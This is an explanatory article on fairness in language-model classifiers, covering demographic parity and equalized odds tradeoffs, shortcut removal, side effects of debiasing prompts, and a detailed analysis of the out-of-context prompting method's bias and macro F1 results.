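No classifier that satisfies demographic parity on this data can get a macro F1 above 0.867. A perfect model would therefore lose at least 0.13 by satisfying parity, regardless of how the prompt was worded. Relaxing the requirement reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it. If the flag rates may differ by 5 percentage points, the error rates must still add up to at least 15 points.

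Zhao and Gordon also note that a low overall error rate can hide the damage. If group A wrote a tenth of the comments and the model flags 10% of each group, the model can be wrong about just 2% of all comments but a fifth of group A's, because all the errors fall on that group.

The bound can't by itself explain why a mediocre classifier loses F1, though. A model that already mislabels 15% of each group has error rates that add up to 30%, well above the 20% minimum, so the theorem doesn't require it to get any worse.

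It also does not apply to equalized odds, which compares the groups separately within each true label. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, because it flags all the toxic comments in both groups and none of the harmless ones, whatever the base rates are. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that a perfect predictor also satisfies accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups.

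Of Cotta and Maddison's four datasets with right answers, only the product reviews require demographic parity. The true label defines the strata in the toxic comments, biographies and clinical notes, so if a method lowers F1 on those, the unavoidable loss from demographic parity isn't the reason.

### Losing a shortcut

Equalized odds can still lower the score of an imperfect model, because the model may have been using the protected attribute as a clue. One task in Cotta and Maddison's tests is to decide from a biography whether a person is a nurse or a surgeon. Suppose 90% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men. A program that uses only the pronouns, answering "nurse" for every woman and "surgeon" for every man, gets 87.5% right on equal numbers of nurses and surgeons. On a test set where half of each occupation are women, the same program gets 50%, the same as random guessing.

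Machine-learning researchers call this kind of clue a shortcut or a spurious correlation. A model that stops using it will do worse on data where the correlation still holds, but may do better once it changes.

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an earlier and smaller language model, to predict whether readers found an Amazon review helpful. They set the threshold for "helpful" so that 70% of the negative reviews passed it but only 30% of the positive ones, which made sentiment useful for predicting the label. On test reviews where this pattern was reversed, with 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones counted as helpful, the ordinary model did worse than chance. Versions trained with a penalty for depending on sentiment did somewhat worse on data that resembled the training set and better on data that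 didn't.

The appropriate penalty depended on whether the text influenced the label or the reverse. Veitch and colleagues needed a penalty based on demographic parity to predict helpfulness, because the text influences that label. Their second task was to predict whether a product belonged to the clothing category. This required a penalty based on equalized odds, because the category influences the text. When they used the demographic-parity penalty on the second task, the model became more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

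Makar and D'Amour found something similar with chest X-rays. They selected training images so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. An ordinary neural network did best on new images with the same pattern, but got worse quickly as the pattern weakened and then reversed. A network they trained with a demographic-parity penalty overcorrected and relied on sex in the opposite direction. A penalty computed as if sex and pneumonia were unrelated gave the best results on the test sets that differed most from the training data.

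Equalized odds protects a classifier against such changes because, if a model recognises male nurses as well as female nurses, and female surgeons as well as male surgeons, the mix of men and women within each occupation doesn't affect its performance. Makar and D'Amour proved this for the average loss of a model whose predictions have the same distribution in both groups within each label. They assume that the overall share of each label stays fixed, and that sex affects the images in the same way as before.

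Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on where the model will be used. If a hospital directory will always have the same mix of staff, dropping the gender clue makes the directory less accurate. The case for dropping it then depends on who bears the errors, because the pronoun-reading program misclassifies every male nurse and no female nurses.

Invariance can also make a model lose information that is not a shortcut. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. The reviewer's sentiment affects the length, and the length makes the review more useful. A classifier that is strictly invariant to sentiment has to ignore this part of the text, so it may miss information that would have helped under any conditions.

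These experiments all changed how a model was trained. An instruction in a prompt may not stop a model from using a shortcut.

### Collateral damage

A prompt can also make a model worse at its task without removing any shortcut. The clearest evidence concerns hedging, where the model avoids committing to an answer. Bae and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 3,600 BBQ questions, half ambiguous and half answerable. Their debiasing instruction told the model to treat people from all groups equally and to choose "unknown" if it didn't have enough information.

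| | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 31.7% | 84.6% |
| Answerable questions | 84.6% | 57.2% |
| All questions | 58.2% | 70.9% |

The instruction raised the model's overall score only because "unknown" was the correct answer to half of the test questions. On the questions whose answers were in the text, the model lost 27 points. On a task where every case has a definite answer, such as comment moderation, there is no such gain to offset the loss. The bias score on the answerable questions also rose, from 7.0 to 10.4, so the remaining definite answers were slightly more stereotyped than before.

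The instruction asked for "unknown" only when information was lacking, so the model seems to have trouble judging when that is. When Bae and colleagues asked Llama 3 directly whether each question was ambiguous, it recognised 94% of the ambiguous questions but only 34% of the answerable ones. Their method has the model explain its answer and measures how many words the explanation shares with the text, on the theory that a model without enough information will bring in material from elsewhere. This sorted about 88% of each type correctly. They then gave the model one instruction for ambiguous questions and another for answerable ones, which raised accuracy on all questions to 84.0%. Accuracy was 83.5% when they also added neutral guidance, so the gain came from matching the instruction to the question.

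Overcorrection is another kind of damage, in which the model changes answers that were right or favours the group it was supposed to stop penalising, as in the admissions experiment by Ganguli and colleagues. In *Self-Debias* (2026), prompting ordinary models to correct their own answers on a mixture of fairness and reasoning tests lowered the average score by 6.7 points for a DeepSeek model, 9.5 for Llama 3.1 and 13.5 for Qwen3-8B, whose results collapsed on one group of fairness tasks. The paper attributes the losses to overcorrection or to reasoning that drifts off course, though hedging could produce the same drops. A model trained specifically to correct itself improved slightly, from 81.7 to 82.1, so self-correction doesn't have to lower scores.

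Sometimes a model given a debiasing prompt stops doing the task. When Sivakumar and colleagues tried a published method that combines a debiasing instruction with a round of self-reflection, Llama 3 70B tried to rewrite every sentence it was given and never answered the question.

Methods that rewrite the input also risk changing its meaning. With out-of-context prompting (OOC), the model might reduce the comment "Muslims can't be trusted with children" to "Some people can't be trusted with children" and then add a random religion back in. The result could be "Christians can't be trusted with children," which still attacks a religious group. It could also be "As a Christian, I know that some people can't be trusted with children," which is an ordinary remark. A classifier that correctly labels this remark harmless would then be wrong about the original comment.

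Cotta and Maddison measured F1 partly because a model might turn the input into noise unrelated to the original text. Predictions based on that noise would also be unrelated to religion, so their SI-bias would be close to zero. OOC can also introduce errors on tasks where the strata are the true labels. The user doesn't know the true label of a new comment, so the model guesses it and uses the guess as private information while rewriting the comment. A wrong guess could affect the new text, and therefore the final answer.

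### How a balanced test set separates the two

On ordinary data, a drop in F1 can look the same whether the model has stopped using gender to guess occupation or the prompt has impaired it in other ways. A test set in which gender and occupation are unrelated helps to tell these apart, because guessing by gender doesn't work there.

The table continues the nurse and surgeon example with invented accuracies. "Typical" biographies, those of female nurses and male surgeons, make up 87.5% of the ordinary data. Macro F1 nearly equals accuracy in each case because the two occupations are equally common and the errors are split almost evenly between them.

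| Model | Typical biographies | Other biographies | Ordinary test set | Gender-balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing prompt | 98% | 70% | 94.5% | 84% |
| Prompt X | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Prompt Y | 91.5% | 63.5% | 88% | 77.5% |

Both prompts lower macro F1 by 6.5 points on the ordinary test set. On the balanced test set, prompt X raises it by 4 points, because the model no longer treats gender as evidence and does much better on male nurses and female surgeons. Prompt Y lowers it by 6.5 points there too. It made the model worse overall and did not change its reliance on gender.

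Most real prompts probably do a bit of both. If a prompt brought every accuracy in the table to 80%, the model would have no gender bias left, but its balanced score would have dropped from 84% to 80%. The balanced score measures only the net effect, so a small gain can hide lower accuracy in some combinations of gender and occupation. It's best to look at the four combinations separately.

A fall in the balanced score is strong evidence of damage, except when a model needs the attribute to interpret the rest of the input. Makar and D'Amour mention heart conditions, which look very different on an electrocardiogram in a child and in an adult. A model that ignored age would do worse even on a test set where children and adults were equally likely to be ill.

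The tester doesn't necessarily need new data. Makar and D'Amour balanced their training data by giving each example a weight, and the same weights work for scoring:

$$\text{weight}(y, z) = \frac{P(Y = y)\,P(Z = z)}{P(Y = y,\; Z = z)}$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if label and attribute were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In a sample of 100 nurses and 100 surgeons with the proportions above, each of the 10 male nurses gets a weight of 4.75 and each of the 90 female nurses a weight of about 0.58. The result therefore depends heavily on the ten male nurses. If the model's prediction for one of them changes, the weighted accuracy moves by more than 2 points.

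Balancing can also change how common each label is, which affects macro F1. The scores with and without the prompt therefore have to come from the same balanced set. If one came from ordinary data, the difference between them would combine the effect of the prompt with the effect of the new label proportions.

Cotta and Maddison estimated SI-bias on 200 examples balanced by stratum and attribute, and macro F1 on 200 examples drawn at random from the original data. Random sampling is reasonable for measuring how a method performs on data as they come, but it means that an F1 loss in their results may reflect a lost shortcut, other unintended harm to performance, or both. A shortcut is likely in the toxic comment data, since Cotta and Maddison assume that toxic comments about minorities are over-represented there.

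### When the attribute should matter

For some questions, the protected attribute should change the answer, unlike in the cases so far. A shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but United States law requires it to reasonably accommodate a hijab, so a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong.

Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and classified 32 as rewarding models for treating all groups the same. They built eight new sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. Four sets are about facts, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation or which religious minorities could argue for asylum. The other four involve value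 judgements, such as which of two insults does more harm or who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

They use two scores. Among the questions where the groups differ, let A be the number for which the model picks the right group, B the number for which it picks the wrong group, and C the number for which it sees no difference. Among the questions where the groups should be treated alike, let D and E be the numbers for which it wrongly picks one group or the other. Then

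$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A + B + C} \qquad\qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + D + E}$$

DiffAware is low if the model misses real differences, and CtxtAware (contextual awareness) is low if it finds differences everywhere. Random guessing gives one third on both. Of the ten models tested, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o were the fairest on two older benchmarks, with scores of 0.95 or more, but on the new questions they seldom scored above 0.75 on either measure. More capable models tended to have higher CtxtAware scores, but their DiffAware scores were no better.

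Wang and colleagues then added four debiasing prompts to three of the larger models. One was almost word for word the Unbiased prompt, and another was adapted from Tamkin and colleagues' Illegal+Ignore instruction. DiffAware got worse in nearly every case, with a much larger drop on the value questions than on the factual ones. On the factual questions, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would now answer that neither men nor women were. The asylum questions were the exception, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because a model prompted to be less biased is more likely to grant one group's claim than to deny both.

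Part of this result comes from the model following its instructions. The adapted Illegal+Ignore prompt tells the model to respond as though nobody had revealed any protected characteristics, and a model that does so can't work out which religious group faces persecution. A short request to avoid stereotypes doesn't create the same conflict, because a model can report employment statistics without relying on stereotypes. The results on the value questions are also open to dispute. One set of questions assumes that affirmative action is justified in certain occupations, so a reader who disagrees might see a lower score as an improvement, but that argument doesn't apply when a model gets a labour statistic wrong.

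The insult questions are directly relevant to comment moderation. Wang and colleagues think calling a Muslim a terrorist does more harm than calling an atheist one, because it repeats a stereotype. A moderator who agrees will want the bake-sale comment to get the same label for every religion, but may want the word "terrorist" to count for more when the target is Muslim. An instruction to ignore religion would rule out both the bias it is meant to fix and this difference in weight.

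Rewording the instruction didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues wrote three prompts that encouraged the models to recognise differences, including one stating that treating groups fairly does not mean treating them the same. DiffAware rose on the value questions but changed little on the factual ones. CtxtAware generally fell, because the models also distinguished between groups where they shouldn't have. Wang and colleagues concluded that no single prompt is likely to tell a model when different treatment is appropriate.

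## Six fairness instructions and one rewriting method, tested on five datasets

Some questions in the study by Wang and colleagues had answers that depended on a person's group. Cotta and Maddison instead studied tasks where they assumed the group should make no difference, which is the situation people write debiasing prompts for. They compared an ordinary prompt with six debiasing instructions, a step-by-step reasoning prompt and their own rewriting method, OOC, and measured both bias and macro F1. The study went through two versions in 2024 and appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

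### The tasks and the measurements

| Dataset | What the model decides | Protected attribute | Strata (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Comments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Gender, race or religion mentioned | True label |
| Bios | Whether a biography describes a nurse or a surgeon | Gender | True label |
| Clinical | Whether hospital notes show alcohol abuse, past or present | Whether the patient has a job | True label |
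| Amazon | Whether shoppers found a fashion review helpful | Reviewer's sentiment, inferred from the rating | None |
| Discrimination | Whether to say yes to a decision about a person | Gender, race or age | None |

Toxic Comments and Discrimination have three attributes each and the other three datasets have one, which makes nine pairs of dataset and attribute. Cotta and Maddison ran every pair on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4-turbo and Meta's Llama-3-70B. All three models are old by late-2026 standards, so their bias scores are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison between methods is more likely to remain useful.

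The Discrimination questions come from the set by Tamkin and colleagues. Cotta and Maddison kept five kinds where discrimination had been relatively strong: granting access to a secure network, suspending an account, raising a credit limit, letting someone through US customs and granting a property deed. These questions have no right answers, so macro F1 can't be computed for them.

Each SI-bias score uses 200 balanced examples. In Toxic Comments, Bios and Clinical, these include 50 for each combination of label and attribute value. Amazon and Discrimination have no strata, so each group has 100 examples.

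Every instruction was added to the same standard prompt, which only describes the task. The reasoning prompt added "Let's think step by step". The researchers ran Amazon with only two of the six instructions, Unbiased and Precog, because the other four are about demographic characteristics, which don't include a reviewer's mood. That leaves 150 combinations of instruction, model and pair.

### How OOC rewrites a text

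Take the comment "My Muslim neighbours are running the bake sale this year." OOC handles it in five steps:

1. The model guesses whether the comment is toxic. This guess stands in for S, the true label. Amazon and Discrimination have no strata, so OOC skips this step there.
2. The model removes the attribute. The prompt casts it as an expert in text obfuscation at a security company and tells it to hide every direct or indirect mention of religion. It also receives the guessed label as secret information, which it has to preserve in the new text without stating it. The result might be "My neighbours are running the bake sale this year."
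3. A program picks a religion at random, and the model, now cast as a writing assistant, adds it: "My Christian neighbours are running the bake sale this year."
4. The model classifies the new comment using the standard prompt.
5. OOC repeats steps 2 to 4 and returns the majority answer.

Cotta and Maddison normally used three rounds. They used only one for gpt-4-turbo, because it was expensive, and for Clinical, because the notes are long. A run with three rounds takes ten calls to the model (one guess, six rewrites and three classifications), compared with one call for a debiasing instruction.

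Removal and insertion are separate steps because a model asked to swap one attribute value for another may change the obvious words and miss subtle references. The randomly chosen value can also leave the attribute unspecified. For race in Toxic Comments, the options were black, white and unknown, and for Clinical they included removing any mention of the patient's employment.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

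Cotta and Maddison proved that an ideal version of this procedure satisfies stratified invariance. Their Theorem 1 needs four assumptions:

- The procedure has access to the true S.
- The text and S together fully determine the attribute, so that nothing about it is hidden from the rewriter.
- The rewriter can draw the new text from the correct distribution, meaning the texts that would have existed if the attribute had been different, given the original text and S.
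- The new attribute value is random and independent of everything else.

Write z for the original value, z⁺ for the random new one, X(z) for the text under value z, and x⁺ for a possible rewritten text. Averaging over all the original texts in a stratum gives

$$\sum_x P\big(X(z^+) = x^+ \mid X(z) = x,\, S = s\big)\,P\big(X(z) = x \mid S = s\big) = P\big(X(z^+) = x^+ \mid S = s\big)$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain z, so within a stratum the rewritten texts have the same distribution whatever the original attribute was. The same is true of the predictions, however biased the classifier is.

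In the invented example used earlier to explain SI-bias, the classifier flagged 72% of toxic comments about Muslims and 82% of those about Christians, and it wrongly flagged 30% and 12% of the harmless ones. After one ideal rewrite, half of the comments in each group mention Muslims and half mention Christians. The classifier then flags 77% of toxic comments and 21% of harmless ones, whichever religion they originally mentioned, so the SI-bias drops from 0.18 to zero. The expected number of errors stays the same because the four groups are equally large. Errors could increase on ordinary data, where the attribute may be a useful clue.

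The guarantee covers groups, not individuals. Suppose the classifier flags a comment in its Muslim version but not in its Christian version. OOC's answer then depends on which religion is randomly drawn more often, and with one or three rounds, both are equally likely. Two comments that differ only in whether they mention Muslims or Christians therefore have the same chance of removal, but one may be removed while the other stays up.

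Step 1 is a bigger problem, because the guess itself may be biased. Cotta and Maddison acknowledge that if the model predicts S, the guarantee holds only within groups of comments that share the same guess. Suppose the first guesses have the same error rates as the classifier in the invented example. Let a be the share of comments OOC finally flags among those it first guessed were toxic, and b the share among those it first guessed were harmless. If a and b are the same for both religions, the gap that remains among harmless comments is

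$$(0.30 - 0.12) \times (a - b)$$

If the rewrites preserve the guessed label perfectly, a is 1, b is 0, and OOC removes no bias. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, the gap shrinks only to about 0.13. How much OOC reduces bias in practice therefore has to be measured, which Cotta and Maddison did by letting the model guess S and then calculating the SI-bias with the true labels.

In the first version of the study, *Out-Of-Context Prompting Boosts Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Model Predictions*, Cotta and Maddison (2024) made a stronger claim, that OOC achieves full counterfactual invariance if the different versions of a text are independent of one another given S. That independence is hard to believe for the bake-sale comment, whose Muslim and Christian versions differ by only one word. The proof also showed only that predictions have the same distribution under each attribute value,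 so they could still differ for an individual. The second version replaced the claim of full invariance with the weaker one about strata.

### Effects on bias

Each cell in the table gives the SI-bias with the standard prompt, then with Precog, then with OOC. Precog is the instruction that lowered bias most often.

| Dataset and attribute | gpt-3.5-turbo | gpt-4-turbo | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
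| Toxic Comments, gender | 0.12 / 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.14 / 0.28 / 0.12 |
| Toxic Comments, race | 0.18 / 0.22 / 0.12 | 0.20 / 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.18 / 0.16 / 0.08 |
| Toxic Comments, religion | 0.34 / 0.18 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.24 / 0.16 / 0.22 |
| Bios, gender | 0.16 / 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.17 / 0.15 / 0.06 |
| Clinical, employment | 0.10 / 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.04 | 0.20 / 0.02 / 0.20 |
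| Amazon, sentiment | 0.60 / 0.48 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.10 / 0.03 | 0.07 / 0.14 / 0.03 |
| Discrimination, race | 0.08 / 0.13 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.04 / 0.05 |
| Discrimination, gender | 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Discrimination, age | 0.06 / 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.08 / 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.08 / 0.05 / 0.06 |

OOC lowered the SI-bias in 23 of the 27 settings and had the lowest or joint-lowest score in 20. The largest drop was on Amazon with gpt-3.5-turbo. With the standard prompt, that model's rate of "helpful" predictions differed by 60 percentage points between positive and negative reviews, and OOC cut the difference to 19. The two instructions tested there left it at 48 or more.

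Precog's effect could reverse from one model to the next. On the same clinical task, it raised the bias of gpt-3.5-turbo from 0.10 to 0.18, made no difference to gpt-4-turbo, and lowered the bias of Llama-3-70B from 0.20 to 0.02. The effect could also reverse between tasks for the same model. On Toxic Comments, Precog doubled Llama-3-70B's gender bias. Cotta and Maddison noted such reversals in the first version and concluded that these prompts were not yet trustworthy for high-stakes decisions.

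The next table counts the settings in which each method lowered or raised the SI-bias compared with the standard prompt. The last column leaves out Amazon so that all eight methods have the same 24 settings.

| Method | Lower | Unchanged | Higher | Average change without Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOC | 23 | 2 | 2 | −0.051 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 14 | 7 | 6 | −0.011 |
| Precog | 14 | 2 | 11 | −0.007 |
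| Unbiased | 10 | 3 | 14 | +0.009 |
| Really4x | 10 | 3 | 11 | +0.006 |
| Illegal | 10 | 4 | 10 | +0.014 |
| Ignore | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0.000 |
| Illegal+Ignore | 8 | 2 | 14 | +0.013 |

These counts come from the individual scores that Cotta and Maddison published. Their own tally lists 13 improvements for step-by-step reasoning instead of 14, because the summary column in their tables is one too low in three places. With the correction, simply asking the model to think step by step produced as many improvements as the best debiasing instruction and increased bias in fewer settings.

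Across 150 combinations, the six instructions lowered the SI-bias in 62 and raised it in 70. They did no better on the Discrimination questions, although four of them were originally added to questions of this kind. Those four lowered the bias in 11 of 36 combinations and raised it in 19. This doesn't contradict Tamkin and colleagues' good results with Claude 2.0, because they tested a different model and measured probabilities, which can shift a great deal without changing a yes to a no. The instructions also had very little bias to remove here, since none of the nine scores with the standard prompt was above 0.08.

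### How much of this could be chance

SI-bias is noisy with so few examples. If a model flags half of the comments in each of two groups of 50, the standard error of the gap between the groups is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} = 0.10$$

SI-bias can't be negative and is the larger of two gaps, so noise pushes it up. A perfectly invariant model that flagged half of the toxic comments and half of the harmless ones would have an average SI-bias of about 0.11. The average would be lower for a more accurate model, because rates near 0% or 100% vary less. It would be about 0.07 for a model that flagged 90% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones. Amazon and Discrimination have larger groups and only one gap, so their averages would be 0.06 at a 50% rate and 0.03 at a 10% rate.

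The average SI-bias with the standard prompt on Discrimination was 0.049, about what an invariant model could get by chance, so we can't learn much about any method from those nine settings. OOC lowered the bias in 17 of the other 18 settings and raised it in none, and the average fell from 0.188 to 0.093. Even 0.093 is close to what noise alone might produce. OOC may have removed nearly all the bias in some settings, or a moderate amount may remain that 200 examples are too few to detect.

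The ± figures beside OOC's scores, mostly below 0.01, are standard deviations over three runs of OOC, as Cotta and Maddison explain in the first version. They measure how much the scores vary with the random rewriting, not how much they would change with another 200 examples.

OOC's consistency across settings is better evidence than any single score. Excluding two ties, it lowered bias in 23 of 25 settings. If each setting were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.002% of the time, compared with 69% for Precog's 14-to-11 split and about 12% for the 14-to-6 split from step-by-step reasoning.

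But the settings aren't independent, because they share models and datasets, so it is more cautious to average the three models first. OOC then lowered bias for eight of the nine pairs and left the other unchanged. If OOC had no effect, the probability of this result would be about 1 in 130. When results are grouped by dataset, OOC improved all five, which would happen by chance once in 16 times. The evidence for OOC is therefore good, but it comes from only five datasets.

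It is harder to tell whether the instructions really help in some settings and harm in others. Precog's drop from 0.20 to 0.02 on Clinical could result from as few as nine changed predictions, and its rise from 0.10 to 0.18 from as few as four. Both are also striking examples from a set of 150, in which a few large changes are likely to occur by chance.

If an instruction changed one label in ten, in random directions and without regard to the attribute, the gap in a stratum of 100 examples would typically shift by about 0.06. Precog's typical change (the root mean square over the 27 settings) was not much larger, at 0.075. Yang and colleagues controlled for such random changes in attribute-swap tests by comparing the swap with a neutral paraphrase. The equivalent control here would be to add an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, but the study didn't include one. Its results show that the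 instructions did not reliably reduce bias, but we can't tell from them how many of the reversals were related to race, gender or employment.

### Other models and a later test of OOC

Smaller models might not be able to remove an attribute from a text and write in another, so Cotta and Maddison repeated the main experiment on four Qwen-1.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They compared OOC with Precog and step-by-step reasoning, and only OOC lowered the bias in nearly all cases at every size.

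Text length may be a bigger obstacle than model size. With OOC, Llama-3-70B still had a bias of 0.20 on Clinical. The notes in that dataset run to about 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 256 for the other datasets, and Cotta and Maddison suspect that the model had trouble removing every reference to employment from such long texts.

OOC can also help individuals. In the experiment with invented people, Cotta and Maddison found that it beat the standard prompt in all three tasks, even when S contained just one background fact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the texts, which were short and artificial. The irrelevant detail was always explicit, which made it unusually easy to remove.

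Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, independently tested OOC on six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct after reading a comment such as "I think this solution is incorrect". The researchers arranged the data so that 95% of the correct solutions came with that comment, and most of the incorrect ones came with praise or doubt. In the other task, the models distinguished attorneys from paralegals in biographies where nearly all the attorneys were women and nearly all the paralegals were men, the reverse of the pattern in the original data.

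They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method, without fine-tuning | Maths solutions | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| OOC | 0.552 | 0.777 |
| Equal-weight average over edited versions | 0.609 | 0.792 |

On the maths task, the standard prompt did far worse than guessing because the models followed the user's opinion. OOC removed most of that influence, but the models then did only slightly better than chance. On the occupations task, OOC helped a little. The test doesn't directly check the results of Cotta and Maddison, since it measured neither SI-bias nor macro F1 and included no debiasing instructions. By design, following the shortcut also leads to wrong answers on the test's data, so a method that removes the shortcut should raise the score.

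The equal-weight average did better than OOC on both tasks. It produces one edited version of the text for each value of the attribute, has the model classify each version, and averages the probabilities. Matton and colleagues point to two differences from OOC. In OOC, the model that makes the prediction also edits the text, whereas for the equal-weight average they used simple rules to edit the maths comments and a stronger model, Claude Opus, to edit the biographies. OOC also tells the editor to preserve the predicted label, which on the maths task often came from the user's opinion. Preserving that label could reintroduce the bias, as in the formula above, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two differences.

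Averaging has another advantage over voting. Under the assumptions of Matton and colleagues, changing the attribute to z shifts the model's log odds by a fixed amount:

$$\lambda(z) = \log \frac{P(Z = z \mid Y = 1)}{P(Z = z \mid Y = 0)}$$

The probabilities here are those in the training data. Suppose that 90% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons in that data are women, and that the content of a biography, apart from gender, makes it 80% likely that the person is a nurse. The model would then give "nurse" a probability of 96% for the female version and 32% for the male version. The average is 64%, so the answer is "nurse", which is right 80% of the time. OOC classifies each rewrite separately and counts votes, so its answer is a coin toss when the two versions get different labels, as they do here. With these figures, that happens whenever the content puts the probability of "nurse" between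 about 14% and 89%. Averaging has the drawback of requiring the model's probabilities, while OOC requires only its answers.

### Effects on macro F1

Cotta and Maddison report that OOC changed macro F1 by no more than 0.05 when averaged over the datasets. The fairness instructions caused larger losses, and their effects varied more. Cotta and Maddison therefore conclude that debiasing instructions are unreliable in zero-shot use.

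The evidence that OOC's performance varies less across tasks is thinner than the evidence on bias. Both 2024 versions of the paper show F1 changes only in graphs, so readers can't calculate each instruction's spread across tasks from the text. In the first version, Cotta and Maddison wrote that OOC's performance varied less than that of "most" safety prompts, which suggests that at least one was about as steady. The second version compares OOC with the instructions in general. OOC changed F1 by at most 0.06 on individual datasets in the first version, except for a loss of 0.10 on Toxic Comments with gpt-4-turbo.

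Macro F1 is also noisy on 200 random examples. If 8% of comments are toxic, as in the full Civil Comments data, the sample contains about 16 toxic ones. Suppose a model catches 11 of them and wrongly flags 11 other comments, for a macro F1 of 0.77. The score falls by about 0.04 if the model misses two more toxic comments, and by about 0.065 if it misses three more. An average change of 0.05 is therefore hard to distinguish from no change, and some of the spread across tasks would appear even if a prompt had the same effect on every task.

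Noise of this kind affects every method, so it can't easily explain why the instructions varied more than OOC. OOC did have a small advantage because its scores are averages over three runs, which smooths out some random variation. Each instruction had a single run, with the randomness in the model's answers minimized.

A more plausible explanation is how OOC works. A fairness instruction can make the model more cautious and shift what it counts as toxic, by different amounts on different tasks. OOC adds no such instruction in its last step, where the model classifies the text with the unchanged standard prompt. OOC also tells the rewriter to preserve the model's first guess at the label, which pulls the final answer towards the original one. This protects macro F1, but it can also let bias in the first guess survive the rewriting.

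OOC consistently lowered the SI-bias, which suggests that the rewriter did not simply reproduce its first guess. The rewriter also does not seem to have turned the texts into noise, since macro F1 held up on average. Cotta and Maddison again found that OOC roughly preserved macro F1 on the Qwen-1.5 models at every size. These comparisons all use the standard prompt as the baseline, and its errors remain, so a model that was poor at recognising toxic comments before OOC was still poor at it afterwards.

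## Worst-case performance loss: what the figure means and how to estimate it

An average F1 change of no more than 0.05 is reassuring to someone who runs OOC on many tasks, but a moderator with one forum gets that forum's result, which could be much worse. Cotta and Maddison also report the largest loss they found with OOC, a drop of 0.10 on Toxic Comments with gpt-4-turbo.

That figure is a worst-case loss, the largest drop in macro F1 over the tasks and models tested:

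$$L_{\max} = \max_{t \in T,\; m \in M} \Big( F1_{\text{without}}(t, m) - F1_{\text{with}}(t, m) \Big)$$

T is the set of tested tasks, M is the set of tested models, and "with" and "without" indicate whether the intervention was applied. If a method improved every result, its worst-case loss would be negative.

For OOC, T contains four datasets, because the Discrimination questions have no right answers, and M contains three models, which makes 12 comparisons. The paper doesn't specify whether the 0.10 loss is for one protected attribute in Toxic Comments or is an average over gender, race and religion. If it is an average, OOC lost at least 0.10 on one of the three.

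The model with the largest loss, gpt-4-turbo, also had the least protection against bad rewrites, because Cotta and Maddison used a single rewrite for it and so had no majority vote. If each rewrite had a 20% chance of leading to the wrong label, a majority of three independent rewrites would be wrong 10.4% of the time. Voting would probably help less than that in practice, because real rewrites of the same comment share the model's first guess and so aren't independent. Using a single rewrite isn't enough to explain the loss, since all three models used one on the clinical notes and none of them lost as much.

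### What a loss of 0.10 looks like

The number of mistakes it takes to lower F1 by a given amount depends on whether they are false positives or false negatives. The table starts from the earlier invented test set of 200 comments, 20 of them toxic, and shows two ways F1 could fall by about 0.10.

| | Before | More misses | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments caught | 14 | 8 | 14 |
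| Toxic comments missed | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| False alarms | 14 | 13 | 30 |
| Harmless comments left alone | 166 | 167 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.820 |
| **Macro F1** | **0.763** | **0.660** | **0.665** |

On a forum with 10,000 comments and the same share of toxic ones, the first change would leave another 300 toxic comments online, and the second would remove another 800 harmless ones. If the two labels were equally common and the errors were evenly split between them, an F1 loss of 0.10 would mean 1,000 extra mistakes. The forum's owner needs the confusion table as well as the F1 loss, because missing toxic comments and removing harmless ones have different remedies.

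### The worst task and the worst-off group

In machine learning, "worst case" often refers instead to the group on which a model performs worst within one task. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a training method that minimizes the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. It failed at first because large networks could fit every group's training examples perfectly and still do badly on new examples from some groups. With stronger limits on how closely the network fitted its training data, accuracy for the worst-off group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points.

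Worst-group accuracy measures the level of performance within one task, whereas worst-case loss compares changes in performance across tasks. A prompt can improve one and worsen the other. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) defined groups by combining the true label with an irrelevant attribute, then told models to ignore that attribute. In CivilComments, the attribute was the identity mentioned. In MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, the attribute was the presence of words such as "no" and "never".

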